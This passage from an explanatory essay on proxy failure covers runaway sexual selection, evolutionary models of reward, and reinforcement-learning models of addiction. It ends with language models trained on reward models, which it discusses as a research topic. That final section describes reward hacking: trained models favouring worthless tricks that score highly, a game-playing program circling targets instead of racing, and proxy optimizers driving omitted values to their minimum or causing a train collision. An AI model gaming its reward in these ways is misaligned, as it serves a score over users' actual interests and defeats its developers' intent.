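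Frankel and Kartik's result depends on the receiver caring about quality. The advice can reverse if she cares enough about gaming ability instead, as she may have reason to do when choosing a mate.

### When the proxy becomes the goal

A peahen's sons inherit their father's tail as well as his health. If other peahens like large tails, a father who is good only at growing a large one may still be a good choice, because his sons will attract mates. In that case, contract theory's assumption that the goal does not depend on the proxy fails.

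Ronald Fisher described how this could cause a preference to run away. Suppose that a long-tailed son has a 40% chance of surviving to breed and a short-tailed son has an 80% chance. The number of matings each can expect depends on what other females prefer:

| Other females | Long-tailed son | Short-tailed son |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer long tails | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Have no preference | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |

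In the first population, a female does best to choose a long-tailed mate even though his sons are half as likely to survive. In the second, she does best to choose a short-tailed one. A preference can therefore persist because it is common, even if long tails do not indicate health.

In a commentary on John and colleagues' article, Peter Nonacs argues that runaway selection is not proxy failure, because a peahen's real goal is to have more grandchildren than her rivals, and a large tail predicts this accurately. Healthy sons who attract no mates would be a wasted investment.

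John and colleagues accept that this perspective is valid but ask the reader to imagine peafowl on a neighbouring island, where predators have prevented large tails from spreading. These birds would waste less on display and have greater average fitness. In the table, too, twice as many males survive in a population with short tails. No one disputes the mechanism, so the disagreement is about whose goal to use. Runaway selection is a success for each peahen, given what the others prefer, but a failure if the goal is the welfare of the population.

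Nonacs similarly argues that it would make no sense for a newborn marsupial to win a teat by growing strong forearms if this left it too weak to reproduce, because its own goal is to become a mother. This rules out extreme overinvestment, but the conflict remains. An offspring somewhat less likely to survive than its sibling can still spread its genes by taking the sibling's teat, as in the example of the embryo with a chance between 40% and 80%.

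Biologists have had equations for runaway selection since the early 1980s, when Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick modelled how preferences and displays evolve together. Here is a much simplified version. Let *T* be the average tail length, measured from the length that is best for survival, and *P* the average length that females prefer. Tails evolve towards the preference, and the preference changes too, because females who like long tails tend to have long-tailed fathers and so carry genes for both:

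Δ*T* = *P* − *T*

Δ*P* = *c*(*P* − *T*)

Here *c* is the genetic covariance between tail and preference, relative to the genetic variance in tails. Each generation multiplies the gap between *P* and *T* by *c*. Suppose *T* starts at 0 and *P* at 1. If *c* is 0.5, the gap halves each generation, and *T* and *P* both settle at 2. If *c* is 1.5, the gap grows by half each generation, and tails keep lengthening, at least until the model stops being realistic.

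When *c* is below 1, the result depends on where the population started. A preference that began at 3 would have led to a tail of 6. But if choosiness even slightly reduces a female's fitness, which pulls *P* towards zero, the only resting point is no preference and the tail that is best for survival. Whether a useless ornament can last therefore depends partly on how much time and risk it takes for females to find a male that has one, which biologists can measure.

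### The proxy treadmill

The model of runaway selection follows one display and one preference. McCoy and Haig describe a longer process, which they call the proxy treadmill. Animals evolve ways to exaggerate a signal, receivers evolve stricter tests, and the cycle starts again. John and colleagues identify three consequences:

- Instability: no signal keeps its meaning for long, because new ways to exaggerate it keep appearing.
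- Escalation: receivers demand more of the same signal. If a new feather structure makes males look 25% redder, females can raise their standard by 25%.
- Elaboration: receivers add new tests, such as a vigorous dance, or senders modify the signal, as embryos did when they evolved a longer-lasting hormone.

Old tests tend to remain after they lose their value, because a female who ignores redness while others still prefer it will have unattractive sons. McCoy and Haig compare this to Princeton University, which began to restrict high grades in 2004. No comparable university followed, critics warned that low grades would hurt students in the job market, and Princeton dropped the policy in 2014.

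A poor signal can also survive because ignoring it when it is true does great harm. Nonacs gives the example of warning colours, which many harmless species copy from poisonous ones. Suppose a predator gains 1 from eating harmless prey and loses 20 from attacking poisonous prey. It should avoid the colour if more than about 5% of the animals that display it are poisonous, so the signal could be false 19 times out of 20 and still be barely worth heeding.

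The treadmill gives a biological reason for John and colleagues' doubts about equilibrium models. If new tricks keep arising, a signalling system may reach equilibrium only briefly or not at all. Biologists who rely on equilibrium models, however, infer that a surviving signal must be informative enough to be worth using.

How well an equilibrium model works here depends on how often new mutations appear and how long they take to spread. The signal was fully informative before the mutation appeared and again after every embryo had it. If a mutation takes 100 generations to spread and a new one appears every 1,000, the signal is fully informative 90% of the time, and an equilibrium model is a good approximation. If a new one appears every 100 generations, the signal is nearly always muddled, and the model misses most of what happens.

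In another commentary on the same article, Keith Harris compares three rates: how fast preferences change, how fast animals invest more in the signal, and how fast the cost of producing the signal falls. The handicap principle assumes that preferences change fastest and costs hardly change, in which case costly signals can stay honest. If costs fall faster than investment rises, even costly signals will inflate, unless something else limits how fast the signals can grow. If preferences change slowly, inflated signals last longer and the treadmill slows.

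In the redness example, suppose the cost of redness falls by 10% per generation for all males. Females must then raise their threshold by about 11% per generation to keep it equally costly to reach. If the threshold stays at 1.5, after four generations reaching it costs a sickly male 0.98, which is less than the value of mating, and the signal stops separating the two kinds of male.

Harris developed the scheme from a model of signal inflation that he and two colleagues published in 2020. That model kept the cost per unit of signal fixed, and he writes that nobody has modelled how falling costs cause signals to inflate and then be replaced. His three-rate scheme therefore indicates which outcomes to expect but doesn't give a full set of equations.

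*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) presents a dynamic economic model in which an agent knows his own type and can secretly inflate a noisy performance measure, while the principal watches the measure and decides when to end the relationship. The model combines hidden type with hidden action, as when a start-up can inflate its results for an investor. In the model, expected performance often rises just before the relationship ends, and too much transparency can prevent the principal from learning. If both sides are extremely patient, she learns nothing useful from the measure. A mother's body also monitors a signal and can end the pregnancy, but the model assumes that both sides are already playing their best strategies, so it cannot describe tricks that have yet to evolve.

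Existing equations cover parts of the treadmill. Signalling theory explains when a display can stay honest, models of muddled information show how it loses accuracy as stakes rise, and coevolution models show how a preference can escalate. John and colleagues cite a 1995 model by Iwasa and Pomiankowski in which runaway selection also produces more elaborate displays. The full cycle, in which one test fails and animals evolve another, has been described only in words.

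The treadmill model makes predictions that could turn out false. McCoy and Haig expect the binding sites of the mother's hormone receptors to have evolved unusually fast in species whose embryos imitate her hormones. They also expect females to rely on more independent signals in species where few males succeed in mating. Finding neither pattern would count against the treadmill, whereas large hormone levels and long tails alone fit several other explanations. Even if both predictions hold, a complete model would still need to explain how often new tricks arise, because that rate determines whether a signal is reliable or gamed for most of its history.

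## Dopamine and addiction: is there a principal inside the brain?

A peahen and a pregnant mammal both screen other organisms, but John and colleagues also apply their account to the parts of a single brain. As far as they know, nobody had done this before. Their main example is addiction.

Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal one another. John and colleagues describe it as one of the brain's proxies for value. They link it more closely to wanting something than to liking it, though people often call it the pleasure chemical. Bursts of dopamine accompany unexpected rewards and help strengthen the synapses, or connections between cells, that represent whatever led to the reward. The stronger these synapses become, the more attention, energy and time the brain gives to that thing or action.

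In John and colleagues' terms, the goal is the organism's fitness or wellbeing, and the agents are neural representations that compete for credit. The regulator is the circuit linking the basal ganglia, thalamus and prefrontal cortex, which settles the competition. Addictive drugs raise the dopamine signal directly, so the brain overvalues whatever leads to the drug. Repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and ordinary pursuits seem less worthwhile.

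Economists have modelled the brain as an agency problem in two ways. Some treat natural selection as the principal and the whole organism as the agent, while others place both principal and agent inside the brain.

### Why selection would work through tastes

In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) compare an animal to the manager of a firm, an analogy they credit to Ken Binmore. A manager knows more than the owner about the daily business. Similarly, an animal can see where food is this week, which its genes cannot specify in advance. But the animal cannot learn in one lifetime which diet would give it the most descendants. It therefore does best to inherit its tastes and work out for itself how to satisfy them.

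This does not explain why animals want food and sex rather than offspring. Robson and Robalino answer that animals have too few offspring to learn from. Suppose option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal tries each option once and then sticks with the one that yielded more, choosing at random if they tie. It will choose B a third of the time and then average 1.56 offspring, compared with 1.67 for an animal born preferring A. After ten generations, the line with the inborn preference would have about twice as many descendants.

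Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, proves a more general result for an individual who repeatedly chooses between gambles with unknown odds. Each gamble yields consumption, which determines how fast the individual has offspring (Robson, 2001, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*). If the individual's utility from consumption matches that rate, a simple rule of thumb leads to the best choice in the long run. Any rule that works for all possible odds must behave as if it contained the same utility function.

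This reverses the usual reason for a proxy. A school board pays for test scores because it cannot observe learning. Selection acts on descendants directly, but the animal needs a proxy because its descendants arrive too late and are too few to guide its choices. In Robson's model, the reward for each level of consumption matches its effect on fitness, so the proxy causes no distortion.

### Rewards that correct mistakes

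Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask when selection should reward an action such as eating as well as its consequences. In their model, an animal can accept or refuse some food. It survives with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it does not, but it sees only noisy signals of both. It must also interpret every signal by the same rule, because genes cannot supply a separate one for each situation. Survival is worth 1 to the animal, and eating gives it an extra utility of *y*. It therefore eats if

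*y* + *δ* > 0

where *δ* is its own estimate of *p* − *q*. The best *y* makes the animal indifferent exactly when eating and refusing are equally good on average:

E[*p* − *q* | *δ* = −*y*] = 0

If the animal interprets its signals correctly, the best *y* is zero.

In one of their examples, the animal sees *p* accurately, and *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Refusing always gives a one-in-three chance of survival, but the animal's guess at that chance is random. The best *y* is 1/3. The formulas imply the following survival rates:

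| Rule | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| No reward for eating | 50.0% |
| Best reward for eating | 52.5% |
| Perfect knowledge | 55.6% |

The taste for food makes up for less than half of what the animal loses through ignorance. A single reward cannot correct every mistake, so it sometimes makes the animal eat when it should not.

John and colleagues list sweetness as a proxy for nutrition, and this model could explain a taste for it. Samuelson and Swinkels themselves use steak and cashews to explain why food is harder to resist when it is in view. People may judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well but underestimate the risk of a famine next year. A taste for meat strong enough to stop them passing up food in front of them would also send them on foolish hunts. Selection can get around this by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten. In this account, temptation is part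 of a well-designed reward. That may also be relevant to drug users who crave a drug when they see it, although the model is not about drugs.

### Happiness on a limited scale

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, start from two physical limits. Happiness has a highest and lowest possible level, which they set at 1 and 0. People also cannot tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Selection favours the happiness function that best helps people find the most productive option within these limits.

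Suppose a forager's harvest varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 kg. She must choose between two plans whose averages differ by 0.1 kg, and she notices differences in expected happiness only above 0.01:

| Average harvests | How happiness depends on the harvest | Difference in expected happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9.9 kg | Rises steadily from 0 at 0 kg to 1 at 20 kg | 0.005 |
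| 10 and 9.9 kg | Jumps from 0 to 1 at 10 kg | 0.040 |
| 15 and 14.9 kg | Jumps from 0 to 1 at 10 kg | Almost 0 |
| 15 and 14.9 kg | Jumps from 0 to 1 at 15 kg | 0.040 |

The agent can identify the better plan only if her happiness jumps near the harvest she should expect. Rayo and Becker prove that the best possible happiness function in their model is a jump at a threshold harvest. As the smallest difference in happiness she can notice shrinks, the threshold approaches the average harvest under the best plan. When conditions improve, the threshold has to rise, so she is still happy only half of the time.

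If harvests persist from year to year, the best threshold can be last year's harvest, which means that people get used to good fortune. If neighbours share the same weather, the threshold should also depend on their harvests, much as a firm compares its salespeople to filter out a boom that helps them all. In one version it equals

own last harvest + neighbours' current average − neighbours' last average

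If a woman's harvest stays at 10 kg while her neighbours' rises from 10 to 12 kg and stays there, her threshold is 12 in the first year and 10 in the next. She is probably unhappy at first but then gets used to their success.

Rayo and Becker note that their problem resembles designing a bonus for hidden effort. The threshold works like a sales target that rises after a good year. Someone who realized this might hold back, although Rayo and Becker cite evidence that people underestimate how much they will adapt. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, suggest that selection could reduce this problem by separating the utility that guides choices from the utility people later experience. People would then routinely expect more from a choice than they get. This resembles the distinction between wanting and liking, although the model does not involve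 drugs.

These models explain why rewards are indirect, relative and sometimes disappointing, but they do not explain addiction, because each assumes that selection has already fitted the reward to the environment. Rayo and Becker say that their model describes the environment of ancestral hunter-gatherers.

### Planners and impulses

In *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (2008), Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo model the brain as a principal and an agent. The principal is a far-sighted system, and the agent is a system that values only the present but knows how much consumption is worth right now. The principal cannot rely on the agent's reports, because the agent would always report that now is the time to consume. The best rule lets a person consume more today only if she also works more today. If the short-sighted system also gives too much weight to temptation, the best rule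 is a cap on consumption.

An invented example shows why a cap can work. Suppose the right amount to drink in an evening is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The impulsive system knows the right amount but always wants 0.25 more, and the harm is the square of the error. The average harm is 0.063 if the system chooses freely and 0.083 if the amount is fixed at 0.5. It falls to 0.042 if the system chooses freely up to a cap of 0.75, because the system can still use what it knows about the evening but can't choose the largest amounts.

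In this model, the far-sighted system is a true principal that sets a rule in advance to serve its own goal. It does not know how valuable consumption is, so this is mainly a hidden-type model. The model does not describe proxy failure, because the far-sighted system limits behaviour directly rather than rewarding a measure that could become less accurate.

Parts of a brain can conflict without there being a principal. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* (2006), Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger show that when computing capacity is limited, the best possible decision system can consist of parts that act as if they had opposing aims, even though the whole serves a single purpose. A person's struggle over whether to have another drink is therefore not, by itself, evidence that her brain is working badly.

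### What a drug changes

If selection is the principal and the organism the agent, the multitask model can treat drug use as a new task. Suppose the only task at first is finding food, and each unit adds 1 to both fitness and reward. The reward is undistorted, and an incentive strength of 1 achieves the first-best. If a drug then becomes available, and each unit of use subtracts 1 from fitness and adds 3 to reward, then *f* = (1, −1) and *g* = (1, 3). With the same incentive strength, the organism supplies one unit of food-finding and three of drug use, which together lower its fitness by 2. The angle between *f* and *g* has gone from zero to about 117 degrees, although the reward system hasn't changed.

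This case resembles the rat farm, except that the principal cannot withdraw the bounty. George Ainslie suggests in a commentary on John and colleagues' article that selection is probably correcting the problem, for instance by favouring a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations. But any such correction takes generations. The failure also does not fit neatly into either of John and colleagues' categories, because the measure was not poor from the start and became poor when the environment changed, not through the organism's pursuit of reward alone.

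The model fits less well if the agents are neural representations. A synapse does not choose its effort, has no cost to weigh and cannot refuse to take part. John and colleagues acknowledge that these agents cannot game anything. As with the hens, though, a mechanical process can produce the same response as a calculating agent. Suppose a synapse's strength *w* grows with the reward it receives and decays in proportion to its current strength:

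Δ*w* = *η*(*b g* − *w*)

Here *η* is the speed of learning. The synapse stops changing at *w* = *b g*, which is the effort the teacher chose. Decay limits the strength of the synapse just as fatigue limits the teacher's effort.

The remaining difficulty is that a drug changes the measure itself, whereas a teacher who drills pupils for a test does not change how examiners add up the marks. The drug acts on dopamine, the chemical that carries the measure in the brain, so it can disrupt the process that normally stops learning.

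### An error that learning cannot cancel

The mathematics for this comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards by trial and error. The system keeps an estimate, *V*, of the future reward that each situation leads to. After each step it calculates a prediction error, *δ*, which is what it got minus what it expected, and adjusts the estimate:

*δ* = *γ*ᵈ(*R* + *V*′) − *V*

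*V* ← *V* + *ηδ*

Here *R* is the reward, *V*′ is the value of the new situation, and *γ*ᵈ reduces the value of later rewards. (This *δ* is unrelated to the one in Samuelson and Swinkels' model.) Once *V* predicts the reward correctly, *δ* is zero and learning stops. Many neuroscientists think brief bursts of dopamine carry this error signal. In experiments, an unexpected reward triggers a burst, but after training, the cue that predicts the reward triggers it instead.

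Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, published in 2004, added a surge of dopamine, *D*, that the drug produces chemically:

*δ* = max{*γ*ᵈ(*R* + *V*′) − *V* + *D*, *D*}

The error can now never fall below *D*, however high the user's expectations are. Each dose therefore registers as better than expected, so its estimated value keeps rising.

In Redish's simulations, the drug had a normal reward of 1 and a *D* of 0.025. The table applies these numbers to a single step with no delay and a learning rate of 0.1, and compares the drug with a natural reward also worth 1. The last column assumes that the user can instead have a natural reward she already knows to be worth 2, and that she chooses each option in proportion to its estimated value.

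| Times experienced | Value of natural reward | Value of drug | Chance of choosing the drug over a reward worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 34% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 37% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.16 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 63% |

At first the brain values the drug and the natural reward almost equally. By the 436th dose, it values the drug more than a reward that is twice as good. If *D* were just extra ordinary reward, the drug's value would settle at 1.025. In this model, then, a small error that learning cannot remove is enough to cause addiction, even without a large reward.

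This is closed proxy failure, derived from the learning rule. The drug never changes, but the gap between its estimated value and its real reward grows with each dose. Contract theory has no counterpart, because its agents respond to the reward they receive and do not learn to overestimate it.

Redish doubts that values really grow without limit, since the brain has ways to compensate. When he made dopamine 1% less effective with each dose, all values stayed finite and the results were similar.

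### Testing the model

Redish's model predicts that users become less sensitive to price. A cost of 0.5 takes away half the value of a natural reward worth 1, but only 15% of a drug's value once that value has reached 3.41. The model still allows for users to consider alternatives, and Redish cites experiments in which people choosing between cocaine and money chose less cocaine when they were offered more money. Payments for abstaining should therefore work, but best in the early stages of drug use.

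These findings count against the idea that addiction is pure compulsion. Holton and Berridge (2014) trace that idea to writers such as William James, who quoted a drinker saying that he would walk in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. A user who takes money instead of cocaine is still weighing the two, even if she overvalues the drug.

The model also predicts two bursts of dopamine in a trained animal, one at the cue and one at the drug. Redish cites an experiment by Phillips and colleagues that found both in rats trained with cocaine. This result supports the claim that the drug keeps producing a signal after the animal has learned to expect it, but does not show that the signal keeps raising the drug's value.

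A more direct test uses blocking. If a tone already predicts food and an experimenter then presents a light together with the tone, animals learn little about the light because the food is no longer a surprise. Redish predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine, since a dose always produces a positive prediction error.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007. They trained two groups of rats to give themselves cocaine, and only one group heard a tone at each injection. Both groups then received the tone and a light together. Later, the rats that had trained without the tone would press a lever to turn on the light, but those that had trained with it would not. Learning about the tone first had therefore blocked learning about the light, contrary to the prediction.

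The result is weaker evidence against the model if *D* is small. If the values of the tone and the light are added together, then with the same numbers as before, the light would have a value of 0.25 after 100 pairings for rats that already knew the tone and 0.71 for the others. The model would then predict weaker learning about the light rather than none, and an experiment might not detect that learning. But a *D* too small to prevent blocking would also need hundreds of doses to have much effect. In 2014 Jaffe and colleagues reported that blocking was absent in the rats that responded most for nicotine, which would make sense if *D* varied between individuals and drugs.

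Redish's later work treats the runaway value as one of several possible causes. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) defend the view that addiction is a malfunction of decision-making. Their original proposal listed ten ways decision-making can go wrong, including overvaluing a drug when planning, misclassifying a situation and discounting the future too quickly. This list is more realistic than a single equation but harder to refute, because if a prediction about one mechanism fails, any of the other nine could still explain addiction.

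### Is it a failure?

Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, observes that addiction is still hard to define. Early definitions treated it as a lack of will and later ones as a disease. Calling addiction proxy failure also requires a goal that the addict's behaviour fails to serve, and critics disagree about what that goal is.

Gary Becker, co-author of the model of happiness, and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addiction can be rational. In their model, past use builds up a stock that lowers wellbeing but makes the next dose more valuable. A user who foresees this may still choose to continue, because quitting hurts now and its benefits come later. John and colleagues object that this approach rules out neural proxy failure by assumption, because it treats whatever addicts do as evidence of what they prefer.

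The theory still makes testable predictions. If a government announces a cigarette tax for next year, a rational smoker has a reason to cut down today, because smoking now will make her want more cigarettes when they are more expensive. In Redish's model, the announcement changes nothing until the smoker experiences the new price. Each theory could be right about different people, or about the same person at different times. Evidence that smokers plan ahead would not rule out a distorted estimate of a cigarette's value, because people can plan carefully even when their estimates are wrong.

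The commentary that recasts proxy failure as adaptive control also uses addiction as an example, pointing out that the dopamine system is working as it should. Addiction is a failure only from the perspective of the whole person and her long-term goals, and it may not be one even then if she is content to be addicted. The commentary describes proxy failure as what happens when one adaptive system tries to control another and the other adjusts in response. That description fits a teacher or an embryo better than a drug such as cocaine, which does not adjust to the person who takes it.

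Ainslie looks for the goal in the pattern of rewards over time. He argues that natural selection is too slow to set people's goals within a lifetime, so their welfare has to consist of reward, whatever that reward's effect on fitness. Birth control, for example, can increase people's welfare while leaving them with fewer descendants. Addiction and healthy choice involve the same reward process, and Ainslie distinguishes them by whether the preference lasts.

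People may have temporary preferences because they discount the future hyperbolically, for example by dividing the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. Suppose a drink on day 10 is worth 4 and feeling well on day 13 is worth 10. On day 0, the drink is worth 4/11, or 0.36, and feeling well is worth 10/14, or 0.71. On day 10, the drink is worth 4 and feeling well is worth only 2.5. The person drinks, although she preferred not to beforehand and presumably will again afterward. Defining failure as acting on a temporary preference gives a definite criterion that doesn't refer to fitness. It also implies that someone who steadily prefers a drug for decades is not addicted, however much it harms her.

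Ainslie adds that some proxies need no link to anything outside the mind. A person can find it rewarding to believe that Matisse painted the picture on their wall, whether or not he did. Such a belief competes with other beliefs by being distinctive or making a good story, and it may become a goal in its own right. The goal then depends on the proxy, as with Fisher's runaway tails.

Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, criticizes the idea that people maximize utility. Dopamine signals prediction errors rather than pleasure, and an organism's implicit goal is to survive and stay healthy. It does this through allostasis, anticipating its needs and balancing many of them at once, which Sacco thinks no single measure of utility can capture. The point about pleasure is consistent with Redish's model, which uses prediction errors throughout. The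 objection to a single measure is more serious for John and colleagues, who say that consistent choice requires one. But Sacco gives no equations for how the brain makes these trade-offs, so it is unclear whether the result would differ from maximizing a suitably complicated utility function.

Sacco also draws attention to companies that design products to trigger as much dopamine as possible. Contract theory applies more easily to these companies than to the brain, because a food company, for example, chooses costly actions, can leave the market and acts knowingly. If customers buy whatever tastes most rewarding, the company will divide its effort between taste and nutrition according to how much each increases sales, as the teacher did with test scores. Customers and governments, unlike natural selection, can respond within a lifetime, for example by reading labels or taxing sugar.

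## Language models trained on a reward model: the multitask model applied directly

A company that trains a language model can choose the reward in advance and change it when the results disappoint, which natural selection cannot do. But like a school board, it can't observe its goal directly. It wants answers that are accurate, useful and safe, and nobody can judge every answer the model produces during training.

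In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The reward model then scores new answers, and training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring ones. In contract theory's terms, the developer is the principal, the language model is the agent and the score is the performance measure.

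### The score and the penalty

Training rarely maximizes the score alone. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the standard objective, which is to maximize

average score − *β* × divergence from the base model

The base model is the language model before this stage of training, and the divergence measures how far the probabilities of its answers have shifted. Developers include the penalty to keep the model fluent. (This *β* has nothing to do with the selection gradient.) Wang and colleagues call 1/*β* the reward strength. It plays the same part as the incentive strength, so it can also be written *b*. If the base model gives an answer *y* with probability *ρ*₀(*y*), and *y* scores *r*(*y*), the trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

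*ρ*₀(*y*) · exp(*b r*(*y*))

Suppose half of the base model's answers are poor and score 0, 49% are good and score 1, and 1% score 2 by using a trick that is worthless to the user.

| Reward strength *b* | Good answers | Tricks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 1% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 70% | 4% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 78% | 12% | 1.01 |
| 4 | 47% | 52% | 1.51 |
| 6 | 11% | 89% | 1.89 |

The score keeps rising, but users are best served at a reward strength of about 2. This is closed proxy failure, derived from the training objective. In the rat bounty example, a reward could help at first and then backfire only if farming rats required a cage. Here the same pattern occurs without a start-up cost, because the penalty discourages making rare answers common. A weak reward therefore mostly promotes good answers, which were already common.

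Capping the score at 1 would also help. Tricks would then score the same as good answers, and at a strength of 6 about 98% of answers would be good.

The penalty also means that even a perfect measure can be too weak. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. If the developer uses those values as scores, with a reward strength of 1, the trained model is neutral only 23% of the time and the user gets 1.23 on average. Scores of 0 and 3 raise these figures to 69% and 1.69. When scores are capped, the best scheme gives the maximum score to every answer the user values above a threshold and zero to those below it. The threshold equals the average value the user then gets from the trained model.

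This developer is fully a principal, because she chooses the reward by anticipating how the agent will respond to it. But she also knows exactly what the user values, and the problem is harder without that knowledge, which developers usually lack.

### From incomplete contracts to incomplete rewards

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some facts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle a group of targets to collect points instead of finishing the race.

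Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask model to reward design. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two: fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. It is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. The designer may therefore need to reward speed less strongly than she could.

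They also contrast people with machines. If a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path, she will walk around it. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that she could lose her job or have to pay for the damage, and she would feel bad about breaking it. A robot with the same reward will knock the vase over. When agents have motives of their own, effort is *a* = *b g* + *m*. The worker has a nonzero *m*, while the robot's is zero. A language model is somewhere in between, since its base model gives some answers higher probability before anyone scores them.

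### What happens to qualities that the reward omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved theorems about incomplete rewards in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and a person wants more of each. A resource constraint limits how much of them the world can contain in total, and each attribute has a minimum level. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world to increase the proxy.

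They prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest level. If one did not, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table adds some assumptions of its own, namely that no attribute can fall below zero, that the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and that the attributes within each pair stay equal:

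| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises while the system corrects an imbalance, then falls below its starting level. In the simplest model of the teacher, a higher bonus never reduced learning. Utility can fall here because the attributes draw on the same fixed resource, as drilling and understanding did when the teacher had only ten hours.

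The model has a principal (the designer) and an agent (the robot). Unlike the agent in contract theory, the robot has no disutility of effort and continues until the proxy is as high as it can go. Scaling the reward up or down would not change its behavior, so the designer cannot limit the damage by weakening the incentive and can only change the proxy or stop the robot.

### When the outcome is worse than the starting point

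Driving an attribute to its lowest level is not always disastrous, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which any incomplete proxy eventually does great harm. Their condition concerns the states that satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the attributes' lower limits. For every utility level, the set of these states with at least that much utility must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the resource constraint or has low utility. They prove that, under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

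Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, tests this condition on a small example. True utility is *x* + *y*, perhaps happiness plus beauty. The feasible states are those with

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

where neither *x* nor *y* is negative. The proxy is *x* alone. At its maximum, *y* is 0 and *x* is about 4.25, so utility is also 4.25. A world that started at (3, 3) has fallen from 6 to 4.25. But a world that started at (2, 2) has risen from 4 to 4.25, although compactness holds in both cases.

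The second world does better because *y* cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, the proxy would reach 4.32 and utility would be about −5.7. The optimizer would give up ten units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness. The theorem therefore describes what would happen if attributes such as beauty could fall far enough, which in some cases they can't.

Neth also objects that the condition excludes too much, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If utility in the example is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, without changing which states are better than others, the condition fails, but maximizing *x* still leads to the same corner.

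Neth proposes replacing compactness with two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its lowest level. Maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. In the example, the best state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, with a utility of 6.64, so maximizing the proxy loses about 2.4. Finding out the true utility and maximizing it instead would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.4 units of utility.

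Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is now above its lowest level, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the current state. Maximizing the proxy then ends in a state worse than the starting point. The condition holds at (3, 3) because no state with *y* = 0 has a utility above 4.25. It fails at (2, 2).

Actual Balance identifies the harmful cases correctly, but it comes close to assuming the answer. The model derives from the competition for resources that the omitted attributes fall. Once we know that they will end at their lowest levels, the condition just adds that this would be worse than today, which is an empirical question for each proxy and each starting point.

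Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the robot can hold constant the attributes the proxy omits, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Neth replies that someone who could measure every attribute and its importance would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding policy is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse. It requires knowing only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to judge when the damage takes time to appear.

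### Proxies that include everything

Even a reward model that responds to every quality of an answer can be a flawed proxy, because it may give some qualities the wrong weight. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how small an error can be and still allow a catastrophe, meaning that unlimited optimization of the proxy takes true value to its lowest possible level.

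In one of their frameworks, the world has finitely many states, and the proxy must match the true values in all but a certain fraction of those states. If no state has a perfect value of 1, a single mismatch can be enough to make an agent choose the worst state. Suppose an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1 will cause the collision.

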